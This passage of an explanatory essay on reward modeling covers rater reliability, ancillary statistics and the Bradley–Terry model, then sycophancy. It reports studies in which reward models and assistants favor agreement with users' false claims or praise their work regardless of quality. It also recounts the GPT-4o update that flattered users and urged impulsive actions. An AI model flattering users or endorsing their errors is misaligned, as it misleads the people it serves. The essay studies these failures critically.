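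Both sides of this dispute use the ancillary statistic. The shorter intervals also depend on the range or on the instrument, and they differ from the conditional ones only in how they distribute the errors. Lehmann and Scholz add that the gain in efficiency from not conditioning usually disappears in large samples. Preference data sets are large, but a single pair of answers may have only one or a few labels, so it matters a good deal who labeled it.

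### An expert and a hurried rater

Lehmann and Scholz retell Cox's example with two workers in place of the instruments, and the workers could also be raters. Suppose one of two answers, A and B, is better, and each has an equal chance of being the better one. A coin toss assigns the comparison either to an expert, who picks the better answer 95% of the time, or to a hurried rater, who does so 60% of the time. Whoever is assigned the comparison picks A.

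An expert picks A with probability 0.95 if A is better and 0.05 if B is better, so an expert's choice of A has a likelihood ratio of 19 to 1 in favor of A. A developer who has discarded the rater's identity can use only the raters' average accuracy of 77.5%.

| Who picked A | Odds that A is better | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 to 1 | 95% |
| Hurried rater | 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
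| Unknown | 0.775 / 0.225 ≈ 3.4 to 1 | 77.5% |

The rater's identity is ancillary because the coin is fair whichever answer is better. But odds of 3.4 to 1 are too low for every label from the expert and too high for every one from the hurried rater. Settling which answer is better takes one bit. A label supplies 0.37 bits on average with the rater's identity and 0.23 without it, so deleting the identity loses almost two-fifths of the information.

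The loss can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an expert picks A and two hurried raters, whose errors are independent, pick B. Multiplying the odds gives $19/(1.5 \times 1.5)$, or about 8.4 to 1 in favor of A. Without the raters' identities, the three labels favor B by 3.4 to 1, and a majority vote also picks B. It would take eight hurried raters, all agreeing, to outweigh the expert.

If both raters were right 80% of the time, each label would have a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, and the developer could safely ignore who gave it. The rater's identity is ancillary whether or not the raters differ in accuracy, but it is part of the minimal sufficient statistic only when they do. Ancillarity alone therefore never justifies discarding a statistic, because what remains must be sufficient. Some statisticians build this distinction into the definition. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022), for example, uses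 the word ancillary only for statistics that are part of the minimal sufficient statistic.

In training, the rater's identity should change the weight of a label. A common way to do this, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, gives each annotator a rationality parameter. In the Bradley–Terry model the loss for a label from rater $j$ can then be

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta_j\,(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

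where a small $\beta_j$ means that the rater's choices depend only weakly on the scores. (This $\beta_j$ is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty.) Suppose the scores of A and B differ by 2.94. An expert with $\beta = 1$ then picks the better answer 95% of the time, and a hurried rater with $\beta = 0.14$ does so 60% of the time. If the model starts with equal scores, the slope of the loss with respect to the score gap is 0.5 for the expert's label and 0.07 for the hurried rater's. One label from the expert moves the scores about seven times as far.

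The score itself should not depend on the rater. After training, the reward model scores new answers that no rater has seen, and the egg answer with the right time deserves the same score whether an expert or a hurried rater labeled it. If the model scored answers higher because experts had labeled them, the increase would reflect only how the labeling work was assigned.

This assumes that raters differ in reliability but not in what they value. If one rater prefers brief answers and another prefers thorough ones, the rater's identity shows whose values a label reflects, and a developer may want a separate score for each rater. Some models therefore make preferences depend on raters' characteristics, such as demographics. The developer could instead average over raters, but would then have to decide how much weight to give each rater's values, and accuracy on factual questions is a poor basis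 for that decision.

The assignment of raters to pairs also has to be random, or at least unrelated to the answers. If a developer sends the hardest comparisons to experts, an expert's name on a label is evidence that the two answers were close, and the rater's identity is no longer ancillary for the score gap. Randomization prevents this, but it creates a well-known difficulty for the conditionality principle. A random assignment with known probabilities is ancillary, so the principle requires conditioning on the assignment that actually occurred, after which the random procedure plays no part in the analysis. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) objects that this would disable some of the most powerful statistical tools in medicine, where randomized trials are standard. With rater data, the developer can still randomize to keep experts from getting systematically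 different pairs and then condition on who labeled what, but conditioning rules out using the assignment probabilities to check a result when the model of the raters may be wrong.

### Separating disagreement from a small difference in quality

The example of the expert and the hurried rater assumed that their accuracies were known. In practice a developer has to estimate them, and preference labels only partly determine them. Doubling every $\beta_j$ and halving every score gap gives exactly the same predictions, so a developer can learn from the labels that one rater is seven times as consistent as another, but not how consistent either is in absolute terms.

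A similar ambiguity arises when the noise belongs to answers instead of raters. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the score gap. If 55% of raters prefer A to B, the model fits a gap of 0.2, whether everyone found the answers about equally good or 55% strongly preferred A and 45% strongly preferred B.

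One alternative is to give each answer a distribution of values, with a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. If the values follow the normal curve,

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal quantity is below $z$. But means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 predict the same choices as means of 4 and 2 with standard deviations of 2. As with ordinary scores, the overall level is arbitrary too. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine the means and standard deviations.

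Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels for individual answers, which they call anchors. One records whether the answer's value exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$, the other whether it exceeds a high threshold $\tau_2$. If an answer passes these thresholds with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

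If the thresholds are 0 and 1, an answer that passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. A second answer that passes the low one 98% of the time and the high one 50% of the time has $z_1 \approx 2$ and $z_2 = 0$, so its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is about 0.5. The two answers are equally good on average, but raters agree more about the second.

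Fang and colleagues tested the method on four data sets in which several annotators had judged each pair. The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek-V4 models acting as judges. With a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on one of these data sets, MultiPref, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 71.7% on the benchmark RewardBench, and the versions with anchors scored between 78.4% and 82.1%. Predicting a standard deviation without anchors gave 73.2%. On a second benchmark, however, the version with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%. None of the baselines had access to the anchor labels, so some of the improvement may come from the information about the answers in the stronger judges' labels. The theory shows that anchors make the means and standard deviations identifiable, but these comparisons don't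 establish how much of the gain comes from that.

The method also does not model who gave each label. Fang and colleagues reduce each pair's labels to the fraction of annotators who preferred one answer, so careless mistakes and real differences in taste both end up in the answers' standard deviations. They found that best-of-N selection improved when they ranked answers by a low quantile, which amounts to subtracting a multiple of $s$ from the mean. This lowers an answer's score when raters disagreed about it, which may be sensible if the disagreement indicates a problem with the answer. But if the hurried raters happened to judge most of the cooking answers, those answers could get larger standard deviations and lower scores although nothing is wrong with them. Keeping the raters' identities would let a developer give unreliable labels less weight without penalizing the answers.

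### When something else is unknown as well

A fair coin has a known distribution, but most data sets involve unknown quantities besides the target. The prompts in a preference data set may come from users, and nobody knows exactly how often users ask about eggs. Statisticians therefore extend the definition. García Rasines and Young (2025), in *Sampling models for selective inference*, state the usual version for a target $\psi$ and a nuisance parameter $\chi$. They look for a minimal sufficient statistic $(T, A)$ in which the distribution of $T$ given $A$ does not depend on $\chi$, and $A$ alone provides no information about $\psi$. They then draw conclusions about $\psi$ from the distribution of $T$ given $A$. The frequency of egg questions depends on the users but not on what raters value, so it can serve as $A$.

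Conditioning can also remove a nuisance parameter. Fisher illustrated this with data on 30 convicted criminals, each of whom had a twin of the same sex. Ten of the 13 identical twins also had convictions, against 2 of the 17 non-identical twins. The target is whether the two groups' conviction rates differ, and the overall conviction rate is the nuisance parameter. Fisher asked readers to grant that the totals (13 and 17 twins, 12 of them with convictions) are uninformative alone about that difference. If the totals are held fixed and the groups do not differ, the chance that two or fewer of the 12 convictions fall among the non-identical twins is about 1 in 2,150, whatever the overall rate.

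Raters' habits can be nuisances in the same way. Suppose a rater tends to favor whichever answer appears first. Let $d$ be the score difference between A and B, and let $b$ be the strength of the habit, so that the rater picks A with probability $\sigma(d+b)$ when A comes first and $\sigma(d-b)$ when it comes second. The rater judges the pair once in each order. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{A both times})}{P(\text{B both times})} = \frac{\sigma(d+b)\,\sigma(d-b)}{\sigma(-d-b)\,\sigma(-d+b)} = e^{(d+b)+(d-b)} = e^{2d}$$

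With $d = 1$, a rater who picks the same answer both times picks A 88% of the time, whether $b$ is 1 or 2, so the habit cancels. Raising $b$ from 1 to 2 does change how often the rater is consistent, from 50% to 29%. Consistency is not strictly ancillary, since it also depends on $d$. But if nothing is known about $b$, a consistent choice could reflect a large difference between the answers or just a weak habit. Cox proposed a criterion of this kind, under which a statistic gives no direct information about the target if any contrast between two values of the target might equally well be a contrast between two values of the nuisance.

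Filtering can make an ancillary statistic, such as the rater's identity, highly informative. In the coin toss between the expert and the hurried rater, suppose the developer keeps only the labels that agree with an older reward model, which prefers A. If A is better, the developer keeps 95% of the expert's labels and 60% of the hurried rater's, so 61% of the surviving labels come from the expert. If B is better, the developer keeps 5% and 40%, so only 11% come from the expert. Since every surviving label favors A, the best clue that A might be worse is how few of the labels come from the expert.

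García Rasines and Young discuss a similar problem in which a researcher chooses a sample size at random and pursues a question only if an initial test succeeds. Among the studies that survive, the sample size depends on the true effect. They recommend modeling the selection separately for each value of the ancillary statistic, if the selection worked that way. For the filtered labels, this means calculating separate survival probabilities for the expert's labels and the hurried rater's. To do this, a developer needs a record of what the filter removed and who had labeled it.

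### Birnbaum's theorem and its critics

In a 1962 result now known as Birnbaum's theorem, the American statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that anyone who accepts both the sufficiency and conditionality principles must also accept the likelihood principle, under which two data sets carry the same evidence about a target if their likelihoods are proportional. Suppose answer A beats answer B in 9 of 12 comparisons, and the developer planned either to make 12 comparisons or to stop at B's third win. The likelihoods under the two plans are proportional, so by the likelihood principle the plan shouldn't matter. But if the answers are equally good, the chance of a result at least this favorable to A is 7.3% under the first plan and 3.3% under the second, so a conventional test at the 5% level would reject equality only under the second.

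Many statisticians accepted the premises but disliked the conclusion. Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, argues that the theorem omits a hypothesis. The proof links data sets in a chain, each equivalent to the next by one of the two principles, and concludes that the two ends are equivalent. This step can fail because different ancillary statistics for the same data can conflict, so two analyses may each be equivalent to the original but not to each other. Evans also recounts earlier objections. Durbin pointed out in 1970 that the proof fails if one conditions only on ancillary statistics that are functions of the minimal sufficient statistic. Kalbfleisch proposed in 1975 to condition only on ancillary statistics that were really part of the experiment, such as a coin toss between raters. Evans and Frangakis (2022), in *On Resolving Problems with Conditionality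 and Its Implications for Characterizing Statistical Evidence*, would restrict the conditionality principle to ancillary statistics that remain ancillary however the distributions of the others change. They acknowledge that this often leaves nothing to condition on.

The dispute hardly affects how a developer fits the scores. The coin toss multiplies the likelihood of every possible set of scores by the same one half, which cancels when likelihoods are compared. Cox notes that likelihood ratios are the same whether or not one conditions. Training that maximizes the likelihood therefore conditions on the rater automatically, as long as the loss includes each rater's reliability. The dispute does matter for error bars, because a developer estimating how far off the fitted scores might be has to decide whether to imagine repeating the study with the same raters or with a new coin toss.

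## Agreement with the user: features that matter only together

Two features of an answer can each be uninformative about its quality alone but completely determine that quality together. For reward models, the most important example is agreement with the user, because whether an answer should agree depends on whether the user is right.

### A yes-or-no question

Suppose a user asks whether four minutes of boiling gives an egg a firm yolk, and adds "I think it does." The user is wrong, so the answer "yes" agrees and is incorrect, while "no" disagrees and is correct. With a yes-or-no question there are only four cases:

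| | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer agrees | Correct | Incorrect |
| Answer disagrees | Incorrect | Correct |

The target is whether the answer is correct. Suppose users are right half the time, whether the answer is correct or incorrect. Then half of the correct answers agree with the user, and so do half of the incorrect ones. Agreement has the same distribution either way, so it is ancillary. Whether the user is right is also ancillary, by assumption. If half of all answers are correct, each feature alone gives zero bits of information about correctness, but the two together give one bit, which fully determines whether the answer is correct.

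A developer who tested features one at a time and deleted the ancillary ones would delete both features. Deleting only one loses the same information, because the other is useless alone. It is better to keep the minimal sufficient summary, which merges the four cases into two according to whether the answer is correct. If a reward model already has that summary, agreement adds no information and the score should ignore it. But a model that infers correctness from the user's claim must also use whether the answer agrees with that claim.

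### Why there is no largest ancillary statistic

Basu (1959), in *The Family of Ancillary Statistics*, showed that ancillary statistics can sometimes together contain all the information in a sample. Basu called an ancillary statistic maximal if no more detailed version of it is also ancillary. In the egg example, agreement and whether the user is right are both maximal, because adding detail to either would separate correct from incorrect answers. No ancillary statistic therefore contains both. Lehmann and Scholz contrast this with sufficiency, where the minimal sufficient statistic is essentially unique and statisticians have explicit methods for finding it.

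The standard example with continuous data is a pair of quantities $X$ and $Y$ that each follow the normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The target is their correlation $\rho$. The $X$ values alone reveal nothing about $\rho$, because their distribution doesn't depend on it, and neither do the $Y$ values. The joint density, however, is

$$f(x,y) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{x^2 - 2\rho xy + y^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}\right)$$

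and here $\rho$ multiplies the product $xy$. The density at $(1, 1)$ is about 3.8 times as high if $\rho = 0.5$ as if $\rho = -0.5$. At $(1, -1)$ the ratio is reversed.

When there are two ancillary statistics, the advice to condition on "the" ancillary statistic is ambiguous. *A Characterization of Most(More) Powerful Test Statistics with Simple Nonparametric Applications* (2023) notes that $\sum X^2$ and $\sum Y^2$ are both ancillary here, and suggests dividing $\sum XY$ by one of them to get an unbiased estimate of $\rho$. For the four pairs $(2,1)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, the products add up to 2 and the sums of squares are 6 and 4, so the estimates are 0.33 and 0.5. The first estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)/6}$ with the $X$ values held fixed. The second has a standard error of $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)/4}$ with the $Y$ values held fixed, which is 22% larger. Evans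 objects to Birnbaum's theorem because of conflicts like this one.

Even the total of the two ancillary sums, $\sum X^2 + \sum Y^2$, is not ancillary. For $n$ pairs, its average is $2n$ whatever $\rho$ is, but its variance is $4n(1+\rho^2)$. *On the Nile Problem by Sir Ronald Fisher* (2013) uses the term first-order ancillary for a statistic whose average does not depend on the target. A developer who compares only the average length of good and bad answers tests for this weaker property. If good answers were all of medium length and bad ones were very short or very long, the averages could match even though length was highly informative about quality.

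One cautious option is to treat as ancillary only what every maximal ancillary statistic determines. Basu proved that there is a unique largest statistic of this kind, which Evans and Frangakis call the laminal ancillary. In the egg example it is a constant, because nothing of interest can be computed both from agreement alone and from the user's correctness alone. Lehmann and Scholz recommend reducing the data by sufficiency first. They discuss a table much like the egg table, with four outcomes and two ancillary margins, where the minimal sufficient statistic merges two of the outcomes. A statistician who had only the merged data would have to split those outcomes again at random to condition on a margin, which Lehmann and Scholz find very unappealing.

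Hallin, Werker and Zhou (2026), in *Maximal Ancillarity, Semiparametric Efficiency, and the Elimination of Nuisances*, write that maximal ancillary statistics are typically not unique. They want to keep statistics whose distribution does not depend on a nuisance, such as the unknown distribution of measurement errors. For example, a GPS receiver's errors have an eastward and a northward part. When the errors are ranked by their eastward part, every order is equally likely whatever the error distribution, and the same is true of the northward part. Each set of ranks is maximal ancillary, but the two sets together are not ancillary, because the error distribution determines how often large eastward errors come with large northward ones.

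Hallin and colleagues also describe an exception, which is normal data with known covariances. Suppose two readings have variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and their means are $\theta + 0.5\chi$ and $0.5\theta + \chi$, where $\theta$ is the target and $\chi$ the nuisance. Subtracting half of the second reading from the first removes the nuisance and leaves a mean of $0.75\theta$. This difference generates the unique maximal ancillary statistic. Many models behave like this one in large samples, which lets Hallin and colleagues choose among the competing statistics. Their method needs an explicit model of how the data depend on the target, which developers don't have for the features of a text.

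### When users are usually right

The egg example assumed that users are right half the time. If they are right 80% of the time, then 80% of correct answers agree with the user and 20% of incorrect ones do. Agreement is then evidence of correctness, with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, so it is no longer ancillary. If half of all answers are correct, an answer that agrees with the user has an 80% chance of being correct, and one that disagrees has a 20% chance.

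A reward model that cannot check the answer can therefore learn to reward agreement. Suppose raters compare a "yes" and a "no" to each question and always pick the correct one. The agreeing answer wins 80% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry model that can recognize only agreement fits a score gap of $\ln 4$, or 1.39, even though none of the raters likes flattery. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the ideal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by $4^{10}$, about a million. The policy then agrees almost always and is right 80% of the time, which is less accurate than before if it was previously right 90% of the time.

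Most reward models can check some answers, though not perfectly. Suppose a model's check is right 90% of the time, errs independently of the user, and indicates that the user is wrong. The check gives odds of 9 to 1 against the agreeing answer, and the user's opinion gives odds of 4 to 1 in its favor. The combined odds are 9 to 4 against. If the check is right only 75% of the time, the combined odds are 4 to 3 in favor. When the check and the user disagree, the model should follow whichever is more reliable.

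A fixed bonus for agreement can't account for how users' reliability varies by topic. Users who are right 80% of the time overall might be right 95% of the time about their own jobs and 30% of the time about medical myths. When the topic is medical myths, agreement is evidence against an answer, but a reward model that learned one average weight would still reward agreement.

### What preference data reward

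Researchers first looked for the source of sycophancy in the raters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or less assertive. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the raters' choices on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of being preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

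In a second test, users stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the persuasive answers were the best of 4,096 samples according to a related preference model, while the corrections gave no details. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions and had no access to fact-checking tools, so their mistakes probably came more from being unable to check the answers, as in the 80% example, than from enjoying agreement.

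*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. A language model graded each answer's agreement with the user on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and classified the user's claim as valid or invalid. Each gap below is the percentage of pairs in which raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

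| Data set | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the pairs that differed in agreeableness. In Community Alignment it won about 52%. The preference is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions and strongly preferred answers that endorsed their invalid moral claims.

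Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a data set with many valid claims can reward agreement for the right reason, yet a model trained on it can still learn a broader link between agreement and reward, as in the 80% example but with real data. They did not train reward models on these labels, so their audit doesn't show how strong a link a model would learn. They suggest auditing the data by validity and reweighting it, which could bring agreement closer to being ancillary in the training set. But as the egg table shows, a model trained on balanced data would lose its reason to reward agreement without getting better at checking answers.

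### How reward models respond to a user's suggestion

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured how a user's opinion affected five reward models on multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. For each model, they kept only the questions where it scored the correct option highest without a suggestion from the user. They then added a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggested an answer, and recorded how often the model favored that answer.

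| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

All five models often dropped a correct answer because the user suggested a wrong one. The test used only questions that the models answered correctly without a suggestion, so a suggestion could only lower their accuracy. Even correct suggestions caused some errors. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, chose the correct option only 60% of the time after the user had named it, so its problem seems to be mainly that an extra sentence easily changes its ranking, rather than a bias towards agreement. AllenAI-Llama-8B shows a much clearer bias towards agreement.

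Some of this deference might be reasonable. A model can favor the correct answer only slightly, and when its own check is that weak, it should defer to a user who is usually right. The rates average over easy and hard questions, so we can't tell from them how much of the deference is reasonable. Still, 58% is hard to justify on questions the model answers correctly by itself, unless it only slightly favored most of those answers.

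Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by subtracting a linear "agreement" direction from each model's internal representation. They measured the result on two different sets of questions. On those that a model got right unaided, they counted how often a wrong suggestion misled it. On those that it got wrong unaided, they counted how often a right suggestion led it to the correct answer. Four of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark show the range of outcomes:

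| Reward model and benchmark | Misled by a wrong suggestion | Helped by a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, GSM8K-MC | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, MMLU | 34.6% → 35.9% | 35.5% → 37.5% |

In 18 of the 20 combinations, right suggestions helped less often after the removal. In the other two, right suggestions helped slightly more often, but wrong suggestions also misled the model slightly more often. On GSM8K-MC, a set of school mathematics problems, right suggestions helped 25% to 29% of the time after the removal, close to the rate for random choice among four options.

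Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is entangled with useful signal inside the models. The 80% example suggests that this is because the user's opinion may be the best evidence a reward model has when it can't solve a problem. Removing the model's response to agreement removes that evidence too. A better correction would make the response to agreement depend on how confident the model is in its own answer, which subtracting one fixed direction can't do. Whether subtracting the direction is still worthwhile depends on how often users are right and how often the model can't solve the problem on its own. A benchmark that assigns the users' suggestions can't measure either.

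### Agreement and praise

Sycophancy also includes praise, which is easier to deal with because a developer can often vary it while holding the content fixed. Removing "Good question!" from "Good question! No, the yolk will still be runny" doesn't change the claim about eggs, so if the target is correctness, both versions should get the same score. But turning a disagreeing answer into an agreeing one changes what it claims. The words "Yes, you are right" are an empty courtesy before a correction, but a factual claim when they are the whole answer.

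A developer can test factual agreement by changing the user's remark from "I think it does" to "I doubt it" while keeping the answers the same. If the reward model can check the fact, the gap between its scores for "no" and "yes" should not change.

Sharma and colleagues used a similar design to study praise in five AI assistants. They asked for feedback on mathematics solutions, arguments and poems, with or without a remark such as "I really like the poem." Although the passage, and therefore its quality, stayed the same, the feedback was frequently more positive when users said they liked or had written it, and more negative when they said they disliked it. This experiment measured the assistants rather than the reward models behind them.

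Instructions to a judge can blur the distinction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." They then trained a small language model on each rubric and on a counterpart that prioritized the opposite value. Models trained on the original rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the counterparts. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to favor sycophancy. When they used 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that a rubric meant to encourage kindness can reward false agreement, but not how often ordinary rubrics do.

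Praise also can't be separated from content when the user asks for an opinion of their own work. If someone submits a poem and asks whether it is good, "it's wonderful" is the answer, and a reward model has to judge the poem to tell whether the praise is deserved.

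## Sufficient for what? Ratings, considered judgment and the limits of the data

Whether a reward model should ignore flattery depends on what its score should measure. Critics of sycophancy usually have in mind an argument like this:

1. A reward should track what people would endorse on reflection, once they have checked the facts and seen how things turned out.
2. Flattery raises ratings without making an answer any better by that standard.
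3. So a reward model that can recognize everything else that matters should give the same score with or without the flattery.

The conclusion follows from the premises, because an edit that doesn't change expected quality can't change a score equal to it. The premises are more open to dispute.

### Approval now or endorsement later

Suppose a user asks for feedback on a job application letter that misspells the employer's name. These invented figures show how likely the user is to click thumbs-up at once, and how likely they are to endorse the feedback a week later, after hearing from the employer.

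| Feedback | Thumbs-up at once | Endorsement a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the name and praises the letter | 85% | 90% |
| Corrects the name without praise | 70% | 90% |
| Misses the error and praises the letter | 80% | 10% |
| Misses the error without praise | 50% | 10% |

If the target is the immediate thumbs-up, all four answers differ in their chance of getting one, so the minimal sufficient summary includes praise. A reward model that ignored praise would predict the thumbs-up less well, and a model that predicted it well would score the empty praise above the blunt correction. If the target is endorsement a week later, only the correction matters.

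*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* makes a similar distinction. A reward that favors agreement is a sign of bad specification when a program can check correctness, as unit tests do for code. When the reward is supposed to reflect a population's preferences, favoring agreement is a "statistical footprint" of the feedback.

In the table, praise makes no difference a week later, but in practice it might. A first-time applicant who gets only the correction may give up, while one who also gets some encouragement may send a better letter and be glad of the tone. If endorsement were 94% with praise and 90% without it, the summary for considered judgment would have to include praise too. The same is true of length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding that two methods of removing length from rewards more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.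 The premise would still hold if "flattery" meant only praise that people would reject on reflection, but then, as with the user's poem, the wording alone wouldn't be enough to identify it.

People also differ in what they prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose, and that caution is welcome in safety-critical fields but annoying in casual conversation. Such differences may persist even after more reflection, so we still have to choose between separate scores and a weighted average.

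Someone also has to decide what counts as reflection. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites experiments in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and others in which participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Whoever chooses the facts and arguments that people hear therefore influences what they endorse. This is a difficulty, but immediate approval is also a chosen standard, and it includes mistakes that users would want to correct.

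### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI faced this choice with the GPT-4o update mentioned earlier. It began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

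OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

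A modest change in weights could do this. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score by 1 point on the primary signal and raises it by 2 points on the thumbs signal. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the total by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the total by 0.2, and training starts to encourage flattery.

OpenAI's tests had the same weakness as the new signal. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and no deployment evaluation measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions, and later called the launch the wrong decision. A test that counts approvals can't show that approval is the wrong target, because a model trained to win approval should do well on such a test.

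OpenAI calls this account an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target, although a person can remain satisfied with a flattering falsehood for years. OpenAI also wrote that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users, and that it was exploring ways to let the public influence the defaults. A few days later it promised to block launches over problems such as deception even when user tests looked good. This requires the company to decide for itself what counts as a problem. It already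 had a written standard, the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy.

### What comparisons leave open

Mathematical results partly support the hope that enough labels would reveal the raters' real values, so that a developer need not choose a standard. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what unlimited comparisons can determine about a reward if raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If raters can compare any two complete episodes, including ones with different starting points, their labels determine each episode's total reward up to one constant shared by all episodes.

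Raters of language models normally compare answers to the same prompt. As Zhao showed, these comparisons determine the reward only up to a separate constant for each prompt. Skalse and colleagues judge such ambiguity by whether it affects the intended use. It does no harm when a policy chooses among answers to one prompt.

The raters' inconsistency helps because it shows how far apart the scores are, while perfectly consistent raters would reveal only the order. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, the score gaps are 1 and 2.

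Flattery can differ between two answers to the same prompt, so it is not part of the prompt's constant, and the labels do reveal how much it affects ratings. They do not reveal whether the effect is a value or a bias. Let $v$ be the quality that a rater would endorse on reflection, $f$ the amount of flattery and $b$ its pull on the rater. Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A beats B})}{P(\text{B beats A})} = (v_A - v_B) + b\,(f_A - f_B)$$

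and the labels determine only the sum $v + bf$, up to a constant. Suppose the blunt correction has $v = 2$ and no flattery, while the empty praise has $v = 0$ and $f = 1$. With $b = 2.5$ the praise wins 62% of the time. It would win exactly as often with a rater who was immune to flattery and who, on reflection, valued that answer at 2.5.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents their values, and a planner, which turns those values into behavior and contains all their biases. An observer sees only the behavior. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behavior, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behavior. A rater who picks the flattering answer may therefore value flattery, value accuracy but be susceptible to charm,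 or value nothing and click out of habit.

The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the reward and the planner, and show that it doesn't help. Three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The person values nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person values exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
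- The person hates what they do, and always picks the worst option by their own standard.

Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original, so we can't even use simplicity to tell a person's values from their opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the true explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation.

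People infer each other's values every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what counts as rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them, but they don't conclude that learning values from behavior is impossible. Asking raters what they want still requires such an assumption. A rater's statement "I don't want to be flattered" is also behavior, and it settles the question only if the developer has decided to trust it over the rater's clicks. That decision is usually sensible, but it doesn't come from the labels.

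### When raters overlook what they value

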